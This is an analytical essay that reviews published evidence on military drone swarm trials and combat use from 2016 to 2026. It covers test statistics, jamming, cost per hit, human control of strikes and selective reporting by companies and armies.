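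The Northrop team brought 274 machines and had 174 in use at once by the end of the event. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) presents this as proof that one operator can control more than 150. The operator gave all the commands, but a commander decided on the plan, an engineer monitored the machines, and eight or nine others helped with logistics and safety. In a run with 100 machines, the swarm found 600 markers in about 20 minutes. This is the closest either team came to publishing a result for the whole swarm, but it covers only one run. The ground robots couldn't locate themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly took part in scouting, the first of the mission's four phases.

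Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report the Raytheon team's results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* On 16 November, with distinguished visitors watching, the team tried to launch all 91 of its physical machines at once and keep them busy. In the first 35 minutes, 74 of them deployed, many more than once. The team then added 30 simulated machines, and the number deployed during the shift reached 103. At least 12 of those must have been simulated, since the team had only 91 physical machines. Adams and colleagues do not report how many machines finished their tasks.

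### Why machines dropped out

Neither paper gives a count of losses by cause, but both describe the causes. The simulated defenders disabled many of the Raytheon team's machines soon after launch, and other machines blocked each other's way over the crowded launch area. The Northrop team traced most of its failed tasks to robots that couldn't determine their location or find a route. Other robots then had to take over those tasks, or the commander had to change the plan, which the team called a "cascade problem".

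The Raytheon team's worst day was 17 November. Its mobile network kept failing for the first hour and a half, and after every restart the team also had to restart all the vehicles. During the main launch, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, drones of one older model began to fall out of the sky. The team mainly suspected that the wind had tilted them beyond a limit in their settings, after which they stopped correcting. Both problems are common-cause failures, so spare drones on the same network or of the same model can't compensate for them.

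The log from that day also had gaps that would hinder an investigation. The mission started at 13:31, but position reports didn't reach the commander's display at first, so the records wrongly show no launches until 13:36. The drones began falling almost as soon as they launched, so the missing minutes are probably the ones an investigator would most need. Two commanders shared the last shift, and the log didn't record which of them had issued an order.

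### One person and a hundred robots

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" They estimated the workload of the Raytheon team's two commanders every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 exceeded the overload threshold, which IEEE Spectrum later reported as operators being overloaded only 3 percent of the time.

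The two commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier might find the work much harder. The researchers expected visual workload to be a main part of the total, but they couldn't measure it because their eye tracker didn't fit under the virtual-reality headset. Instead, they used an average from a model of a different job, supervising one remotely piloted aircraft.

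The 3 percent is also an average over very different conditions. It includes long waits while engineers restarted the network and four sessions in a hotel conference room, where rain limited the team to flying simulated vehicles. In the 35 minutes when visitors were watching and the commander was trying to launch everything, the figure was 16 percent. The longest unbroken overload, just over four minutes, came the next day, while the commander was struggling with the failing system and almost nothing was flying. Repairing the swarm's software may strain a person more than supervising the swarm does.

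Adams and colleagues have good evidence that an expert can usually direct a large group of robots without being overloaded. But a commander who isn't overloaded can still be wrong about what the swarm is doing. Unlike the laboratory study by Roundtree and colleagues, the Adams study didn't test whether the commanders could say what the robots were doing or would do next.

### British and AUKUS trials in 2026

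In September 2026, the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) announced that the Army had "successfully experimented" with a drone swarm in a realistic military environment. The Army flew eight aircraft over eight weeks of experiments. Dstl tested two competing designs, one from BlueBear, a Saab company, and the other from a group led by Applied Intuition. It says the trials let the Army judge how well each design could complete typical battlefield tasks. The announcement doesn't include the Army's verdict or any figures for completed missions, lost aircraft or performance under jamming.

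Soldiers from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which cooperate on military technology under the AUKUS pact, tested drone swarms on Salisbury Plain in 2026. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) published its account on 22 June, but the trial had begun by 21 April, when Glenton (2026) reported on it in *UK military trial drone swarm technology with European allies*. Operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. The drones divided a sector among themselves, scanned it and sent back pictures. It rained almost throughout, which made the trial more realistic than a demonstration in calm weather.

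The trial ended with "assessed missions", but the Australian account gives no scores. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the three countries spent two of the three weeks preparing and planning, then took turns flying missions to test how well their systems shared data. Fast data sharing is an achievement, but it is little evidence of how reliably a swarm finds a target. The British Army also suggests that swarms with AI can get round an enemy's jamming, but doesn't report any jamming in this trial.

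### American trials in 2026

On 8 January, US troops at Camp Blanding, Florida, flew four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that some drones carried plastic explosives and that one lead drone guided the other three to their targets. A defence official called it the first "kinetic drone swarm" on US soil, but didn't say whether or how it used AI. Auterion, whose software the drones appear to have used, claims in Defense and Munitions that one operator commanded three strike drones and destroyed three targets. The claim, if accurate, describes one attack on targets that couldn't move, hide or shoot back.

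The demonstration was an early part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme that planned more ambitious tests. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) describes an event planned for 22 to 26 June at which each company had to fly at least four drones at once. The Pentagon wanted decentralised control, and drones that could navigate and communicate without GPS and under electronic attack. These are the right conditions for testing the defenders' claim. Lockheed Martin (2026) says it showed its swarm software there, but its statement includes no results from the event.

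Lockheed Martin's statement, dated 9 September, is mainly about a defensive swarm that the company flew at T-REX, a US military technology exercise. A radar detects hostile drones, and a truck-mounted launcher releases the defenders, which form a three-dimensional "wall" that changes shape as the attackers move or split up. The company claims that the wall "remained effective after two drones temporarily lost connectivity". It doesn't define "effective" or give the number of runs, the number of attackers stopped or the size of the swarm. Staying effective after losing contact with two drones out of four would be much more impressive than doing so after losing contact with two out of forty. The company also says that the drones locked on to targets, "establishing the ability for active intercepts", but it doesn't claim that they intercepted any.

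One reason for the lack of jamming results is that US forces can test jamming only in very particular circumstances, because it can disrupt aircraft navigation and mobile phones (Defense One, *The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida*, 2026). Several recent counter-drone exercises, including an earlier T-REX, left it out. Testers also don't record results in a comparable form. US military organisations ran 67 counter-drone tests between September and December, but Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said the data didn't allow "informed comparisons between different systems", so his task force turned to performance data from Ukraine.

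Lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle for long. Trimble reports in *Debrief* that the Pentagon's spending plan for fiscal 2027 includes $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

### The answers so far

The table covers what the armed forces and companies have made public. They may have measured more and kept it secret, often for good reason, but unpublished results can't support a public claim that swarms are reliable.

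| Trial | Success of the whole swarm | Jamming or attack | Single robots logged and explained | Comparison with an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, 2016 | Four tasks shown; no success rate | None reported | No account published | None |
| OFFSET, 2021 | Partly: markers found in one run, area covered | Simulated defenders; no jamming reported | Partly: logs with gaps, some failures explained | None |
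| Camp Blanding, January 2026 | One attack; three targets destroyed (maker's claim) | None reported | No account published | None |
| AUKUS, spring 2026 | Assessed missions; no scores published | None reported | No account published | None published |
| Swarm Forge event, June 2026 | No results found | Requested in advance; no results found | No account found | Companies competed; no results found |
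| British demonstrator, 2026 | Army judged typical tasks; no figures | None reported | No account published | Two swarm designs; no results published |
| Lockheed Martin at T-REX, 2026 | "Effective", without a definition (maker's claim) | Opposing drones and two lost links (maker's claim) | No account published | None |

The last column matters for Trusilo's defender, who calls swarms "the logical choice". That claim compares swarms with alternatives, but none of these trials has a published comparison with alternatives such as the same number of separately piloted drones or a few missiles.

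### How many missions a test needs

Suppose that a swarm fails its mission with probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find out how bad the swarm could still be after a perfect record, testers look for the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 runs without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the swarm fails less than about 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 such runs. The same rule gives the figure of 30,000 trial strikes for a risk of one in 10,000.

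If one of 30 runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 15%, and the team needs 46 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 10%.

In this calculation, a run is a whole mission. A flight of 103 drones counts as one run because the drones share the weather, the software and the radio network. Even if all four Perdix tasks succeeded and were independent, the exact formula would allow a failure rate of up to 53%. One successful, independent mission on each of the 40 working days in the British Army's eight weeks would lower that limit to about 7%, which would be useful to publish.

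Testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. If they leave out the days when the network breaks down, they measure only how reliable the swarm is when its network works, and the enemy may disrupt it. They should count wrongful strikes separately, for the reason explained in the depot example. Each set of conditions also needs its own runs. Thirty missions without a failure in clear air are almost no evidence of how the swarm performs under jamming, so a team that wants a 10% limit on the failure rate in each of three conditions (clear air, jamming and decoys) needs about 90 missions in total.

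Comparing a swarm with separately piloted drones takes even more flights. If the swarm succeeds in 90% of missions and the separately piloted drones in 80%, a team would need about 200 missions with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. This helps explain why nobody has published such a comparison, though smaller trials could still reveal a large difference.

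### When the count starts again

The 3/n rule assumes that p stays the same from run to run. A software update can change p, and the earlier clean runs then can't be used to bound it. At Fort Campbell, the Northrop team decided that drones with low batteries should land near a recovery point instead of wherever they found a clear spot. The team wrote the change and checked it in simulation within two hours, and used it with more than seventy drones the same day. The change sent drones that used to land in scattered places towards one spot, where they could get in each other's way. Flights with the old software could not show how often that would happen.

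After an update, earlier flights still show how long the batteries and motors last, and engineers can replay old missions in simulation to look for changes. With a single machine, they can often argue that a small edit has small effects. That argument is weaker for a swarm because, as SPIE's *Swarm Engineering* notes, no way of directing individual drones reliably guarantees what the group will do. Unless the engineers can show that the update hasn't changed the group's behaviour, they have to restart the count of clean missions from zero.

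A new enemy tactic has the same effect even if nobody changes the software. Thirty runs without a failure against one kind of jammer put an upper bound on the estimated failure rate against that jammer only. If the enemy then switches to false navigation signals, the swarm is operating in conditions that nobody has tested. The enemy will also look for the conditions in which the swarm does worst, so an average over the conditions that testers chose may be too optimistic.

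Current programmes leave little time for repeated trials. The Pentagon wants Swarm Forge to deliver "validated swarm packages" in 90 days or less. A team that flew one mission every working day for 90 days would complete about 64, enough to put the upper limit on the failure rate just under 5% if every mission ended without a failure and nobody changed the software. On Salisbury Plain, however, the teams kept refining their recognition software during the trial, and an Australian defence scientist called the ability to retrain models in the field "a real force multiplier". A recognition rate measured on the last day would therefore apply to different software from the version flown on the first.

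Swarm Forge also calls for "in-field learning", which would adjust, during a mission, the drones' confidence thresholds and the types of object they look for. A drone could therefore attack using a threshold that had not been tested before take-off. Testers could treat the learning as part of the system, starting every run from the same settings and letting the software adapt each time. They could then combine the results, but these would cover only the kinds of experience the software had in the trials. For anything beyond that, engineers would have to set a fixed limit on how far the threshold can move and test the swarm at that limit.

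## What reports from combat show

In war, a swarm faces an enemy who jams, shoots and hides, but most published trials included no such enemy. Reports of swarms in combat go back to 2021, so there is some experience to test the view that swarms are the logical choice "for real-world conflicts".

The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* credits the Israel Defense Forces with the first combat drone swarm, used in Gaza in 2021 to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* mentions a "swarm strike" that Israel reported that year, so it is unclear whether the drones attacked or only searched. It is also unclear how many drones there were and what part the operators played in the decisions. The Straits Times adds that outsiders do not know how the drones communicated. Without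 that information, one cannot tell whether they were a decentralised swarm or a group taking orders from one computer.

### Three drones over a trench

Much more is public about Ukraine, where the best-known swarm software comes from Swarmer, a company founded in 2023. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a night attack in which three drones timed their own strike on a Russian position. Swarmer's Serhii Kupriienko said that the operator marks a search area and orders an attack once the target is located. One drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route. The others are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench, and they time the release themselves. The software also sets the order of attack and can adapt if, for example, a battery runs low.

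A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the system more than 100 times, typically with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight at once, and testers had flown 25. The officer's count may include failed missions, so it doesn't establish a failure rate. If 100 independent missions had all succeeded, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 3%.

One scout and two bombers have little freedom. The bombers can attack in only two sequences, and either way they bomb the trench the operator sent them to. Seven bombers could attack in 5,040 sequences, and 24 in about 6 × 10^23. The sequence may not matter as long as the bombs land on the trench, as defenders of swarms would argue, but three drones are too few to test this. According to Firstpost, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, saw Ukraine's operations as an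 important milestone but not yet a full-scale swarm in the strictest sense.

The accounts differ on who finds the target. Kupriienko says the scout drone identifies it. The Straits Times reports that the operator uses the scout to find a target, which the bombers then engage automatically. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), Swarmer's co-founder Alex Fink describes two ways of using the drones. In both, the drones first deploy themselves over an area. Then either human pilots carry out the attacks manually, or operators select the targets and the drones attack them. Fink said the company was "certainly not yet at the point" of trusting the technology to judge whether a target matters.

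All three descriptions could be true of different versions of the software, but the difference between them matters more than the order of the bombs. Kayser and Pletsch want the user of such a weapon to understand what triggers it, know what else is in the area, and be able to limit where, for how long and against what it operates. Swarmer's search area is one such limit, and a commander is more likely to know who is in a trench at the front than who is in a town. But what triggers the bombs depends on whether a person or the scout's software recognises the target.

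### What other forces have used

*Drone Swarms Go to War* calls coordinated drones a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials were more cautious in May 2026. Danylo Tsvok, who directs the country's Defense AI Center, told the news agency AFP that swarms were "in the test phase", and Andriy Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief, called the projects "not yet large-scale", according to blue News. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes drones autonomous, called swarms "completely overrated" and said they made a good science-fiction story, though he has an interest because his company promotes a different route to autonomy. In October, when the Ukrainian company Swarmer announced a purchase of drone designs, it still described the wider use of swarms in combat as something to work on (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Swarmer to acquire some intellectual property of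 drone maker Vataga Drone* (2026)).

Pasika, a system from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, leaves fewer decisions to the drones. They navigate on their own to a preset area and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until the operator identifies targets and orders them to strike. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud told The Straits Times that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have been too fast for individual drones to stop.

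His explanation is plausible. Suppose each drone needs three minutes to reach the front. A pilot who flies five drones one after another needs 15 minutes to deliver them, while a pilot with five already circling can deliver them within a minute or two. But the gain comes from having drones wait in the air, not from any behaviour that emerges from their interactions.

Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight. According to The Straits Times, each has wings of a different colour that marks its place in a queue. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. This seems to need no radio link that an enemy could jam. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and lead the drones behind it to do the same. If smoke hid the red drone for a few seconds, several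 drones could attack in the wrong order, which would be a small common-cause failure. The Straits Times describes this as a risk and reports no case of it.

Most of the largest drone attacks in the news weren't by swarms. Iran launched thousands of drones at cities, airfields and oil facilities in the Middle East in early 2026, but The Straits Times distinguishes these from drones that coordinate with their neighbours. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* had made the same distinction earlier. It said that Iran's attacks relied on mass and that Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 raid on Russian air bases, relied on audacity, while American swarm research aimed for "adaptive autonomy". Defenders of swarms therefore can't count such attacks as successes for swarming.

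### Five drones and a tank

A demonstration on a Maryland farm shows how little a "swarm" may decide. Auterion, an American company whose software flies other makers' drones, ran the demonstration, and Bloomberg reported on it in August 2026. RTVI's Russian-language summary, *Bloomberg*, describes five small quadcopters that rose over a field and formed a V. The operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each drone its own part of it. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, then flew to the tank and hit its side one after another.

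A person had chosen the target and all five aim points before the drones set off. The software only had to keep each aim point in view and correct the flight path. The drones may also have timed their approaches to avoid colliding, a useful but modest form of coordination. To explain why drone 3 hit the turret, an investigator would need the operator's instruction and drone 3's images, and almost nothing from the other four drones. The critics' worry about unforeseeable group behaviour barely applies here, and defenders cannot use the demonstration as evidence that such behaviour makes a weapon more reliable.

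The company's exercises follow a similar pattern. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes an operator who spotted four vehicles and marked them using a feature called Pixel Lock, after which the drones engaged them independently. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Rozouvan that the software could support hundreds of drones, though the largest swarm it had shown was about 20. A larger swarm wouldn't by itself change the analysis, because if a person marks a target for every drone, the group's behaviour is still mainly the sum of that person's choices.

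The same software can be given more freedom. RTVI reports that it can carry out every stage from flight and data exchange to finding and choosing targets. According to Meier, whom RTVI cites, a person must currently confirm any target the AI has chosen. If drones used the software to divide a column of tanks among themselves, the attack would raise the questions in this dispute.

Meier also said that drones with Auterion's support had made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, including hundreds with automatic target recognition. Most of these were probably not swarm attacks. A single drone can make an autonomous strike by steering itself into a marked vehicle, without coordinating with other drones. In April, Janes (2026) reported that an Auterion joint venture was still planning to supply Ukraine's forces with drones that could use its swarm software.

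### Swarms against the alternatives

Instead of a swarm, a commander could send the same number of drones with one pilot each, fire a guided missile, or launch many drones that fly set routes without coordinating. Cherevko's account of Swarmer and two sets of Ukrainian military figures allow a rough comparison. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports the totals that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, published for their drones in autumn 2026. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's count of Russian long-range drones.

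| | Coordinated groups | Mostly individually piloted drones | Simple mass launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | 3 instead of 9 (Swarmer) | Up to 6 to control and maintain one drone | No pilot for a drone on a set route |
| Cost | Higher than ordinary drones; no price given | $1,050 per soldier killed or wounded | No figure given |
| Losses and results | More than 100 uses by one unit; no losses given | 435,700 strike missions; 188,145 targets hit | 4,859 of 6,473 drones shot down in a month |
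| Jamming | Said to be less exposed; no measurement given | Pilot's radio link exposed | No pilot's link to jam; navigation still exposed |

The middle column covers everything Brovdi's forces flew, without separating swarms from piloted drones. But if swarms were "not yet large-scale" in May, they can't have made up much of the total.

The best-supported advantage of swarms is that they need fewer people. According to Cherevko, a planner, a navigator and an operator do the work of nine people. Reports that "a single operator" controls a swarm leave out the planner and the navigator. Lebedenko said that the main goal was to save soldiers' lives, and Brovdi reported that 82 members of his forces had been killed in the autumn. This is a serious argument for swarms, but it is different from the one Trusilo gave their defenders. Even if a swarm were no more reliable than nine people with separate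 drones, it could still be worth having because six of those people can stay away from the front.

Whether a swarm is worth its higher price depends on how often it hits. Brovdi's totals work out to about 2.3 strike missions per target hit, or roughly 43 hits per 100 missions. This is only a rough guide to the hit rate, since one mission may hit two targets and two missions may hit the same one. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $1,000, its swarming version costs $1,500, and each drone is used up in one mission. At 43 hits per 100 missions, the ordinary drone costs about $2,300 per hit. The swarming version would need 65 hits per 100 missions to match that. Drones that drop grenades and fly home spread their price over many flights, so for them, surviving more often could matter as much as hitting more often.

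The same calculation works for a guided missile if both weapons can do the job. To use invented figures again, a missile that costs $100,000 and hits nine times in ten costs about $111,000 per hit. The drones are far cheaper per hit against three soldiers in a trench, but their low price is irrelevant against a bunker that no grenade can damage. A single ranking of swarms and missiles would therefore make little sense. The two also overlap. According to The Straits Times, Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, can be fired in salvos in which the first missile takes the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on. The missiles spread themselves over the targets without any emergent behaviour.

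Simple mass launches are the strongest challenge to the claim about robustness. Ukraine shot down 75% of the long-range drones that Russia launched in October 2026. An attacker who accepts such losses needs spare drones more than coordination. The General Staff put the interception rate at 89% for the ordinary type and 66% for jet-powered versions, so jet engines roughly tripled the share that got through, from 11% to 34%. A maker of swarm software would have to show that coordination increases that share as much for the same money.

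A drone that gets through the defences may still hit the wrong thing, however. On the night of 2 November, Russia launched 193 attack drones. Ukraine stopped 154 of them, and the other 39 struck 26 locations. Drones that are shot down can also do damage when they fall. UA.News' *One target down every 41 seconds* (2026) reports that, after the previous night's attack, debris fell at 14 places in addition to the 16 that were hit. A swarm that could choose a gap in the defences might need fewer drones and scatter less wreckage, which would be a better argument for using one than the number of drones that survive.

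### What jamming does to the comparison

Cherevko reports that Swarmer's drones are less vulnerable to jamming because they coordinate over short distances. The physics supports this, since a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. A signal from a neighbour 100 metres away arrives about 1,200 times as strong as one from an equally powerful transmitter 3.5 kilometres away, so a jammer needs about 1,200 times as much power to drown it out.

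That protects communication between the drones, but not their link to the operator. If a person must approve each strike, a jammer can still stop the attack by blocking the approval. The makers can avoid this by letting the drones continue without approval, but this makes the swarm more resistant to jamming by reducing the operator's control. Approving a strike before the drones enter the jammed area solves the problem only if the target hasn't changed by the time they arrive.

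A single drone can also finish its attack after jamming cuts the pilot's link, if it can keep its aim point in view by itself. In Auterion's demonstration, each drone kept its own aim point in view without help from the others. People who cite jamming as a reason to choose swarms therefore have to compare them with single drones that steer themselves, not only with drones that a pilot guides all the way.

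Adding drones can also overload a swarm's own network, as happened at one stage when Swarmer's drones exchanged too much information. If every drone sends a separate message to every other, three drones send six messages in each round, eight send 56, 25 send 600 and 100 send 9,900. Engineers can avoid this growth by having each drone broadcast once per round or send messages only to its nearest neighbours. But a network that works for three drones in combat is weak evidence that one will work for the hundred that Swarmer was preparing to test.

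### Who counts the hits

Nearly all these figures come from people with something to gain. Swarmer claims in a press release that its software has completed more than 100,000 combat missions. A "combat mission" could be anything from a coordinated attack to one drone's scouting flight, so the figure can't be taken as a count of swarm attacks. The company went public in March 2026. In the second quarter it lost $7.3 million on revenue of $216,000, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Low revenue gives the company a strong reason to impress investors with its combat record, but it doesn't prove that few soldiers use the software, since a company may supply an army at war cheaply. Auterion (2026) announced its January test at a Florida range as a "Global First in Combat Drone Swarms", although the test involved no actual fighting.

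Armies have their own reasons to overcount hits. Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces film every drone strike and store the video in DELTA, a military system, and a state body, Brave1, checks the results. Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026) reports that soldiers earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange those points for drones, jamming equipment and ground robots. The checks make it harder to invent a hit, but the points give units a reason to submit their best footage and to choose targets that look convincing on video.

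Figures can also change meaning as they spread. UNIAN reports that Brovdi's forces killed or wounded 16,796 Russian soldiers in October, while UA.News reports the same number as killed.

Selective reporting can make a mediocre weapon look excellent, even if every report is true. Suppose a swarm succeeds in half its missions, and the public hears of 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Of every 100 missions, the public would hear of 45 successes and five failures, so the swarm would appear to succeed 90% of the time.

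Brovdi's totals are better than most because they count missions as well as hits. If his staff marked which missions used coordinated drones, they could publish hit rates with and without coordination, a comparison that defenders of swarms lack. They would have to match the missions by target, distance and jamming, because commanders probably send swarms where they expect them to do well. The data would probably still omit strikes on the wrong target, because a system that rewards confirmed hits gives nobody a reason to report mistakes.

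Outsiders who saw the damage from a swarm attack would still struggle to tell whether the attack was unintended. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. If bombs fell on a farmhouse beside a trench, the operator might have marked the wrong building, the scout drone might have mistaken it for a bunker, or one bomber drone might have sent another a false position. The crater would look the same in all three cases, so only the drones' records could show which had happened. Quadcopters that drop grenades and fly home can at least bring their records back.
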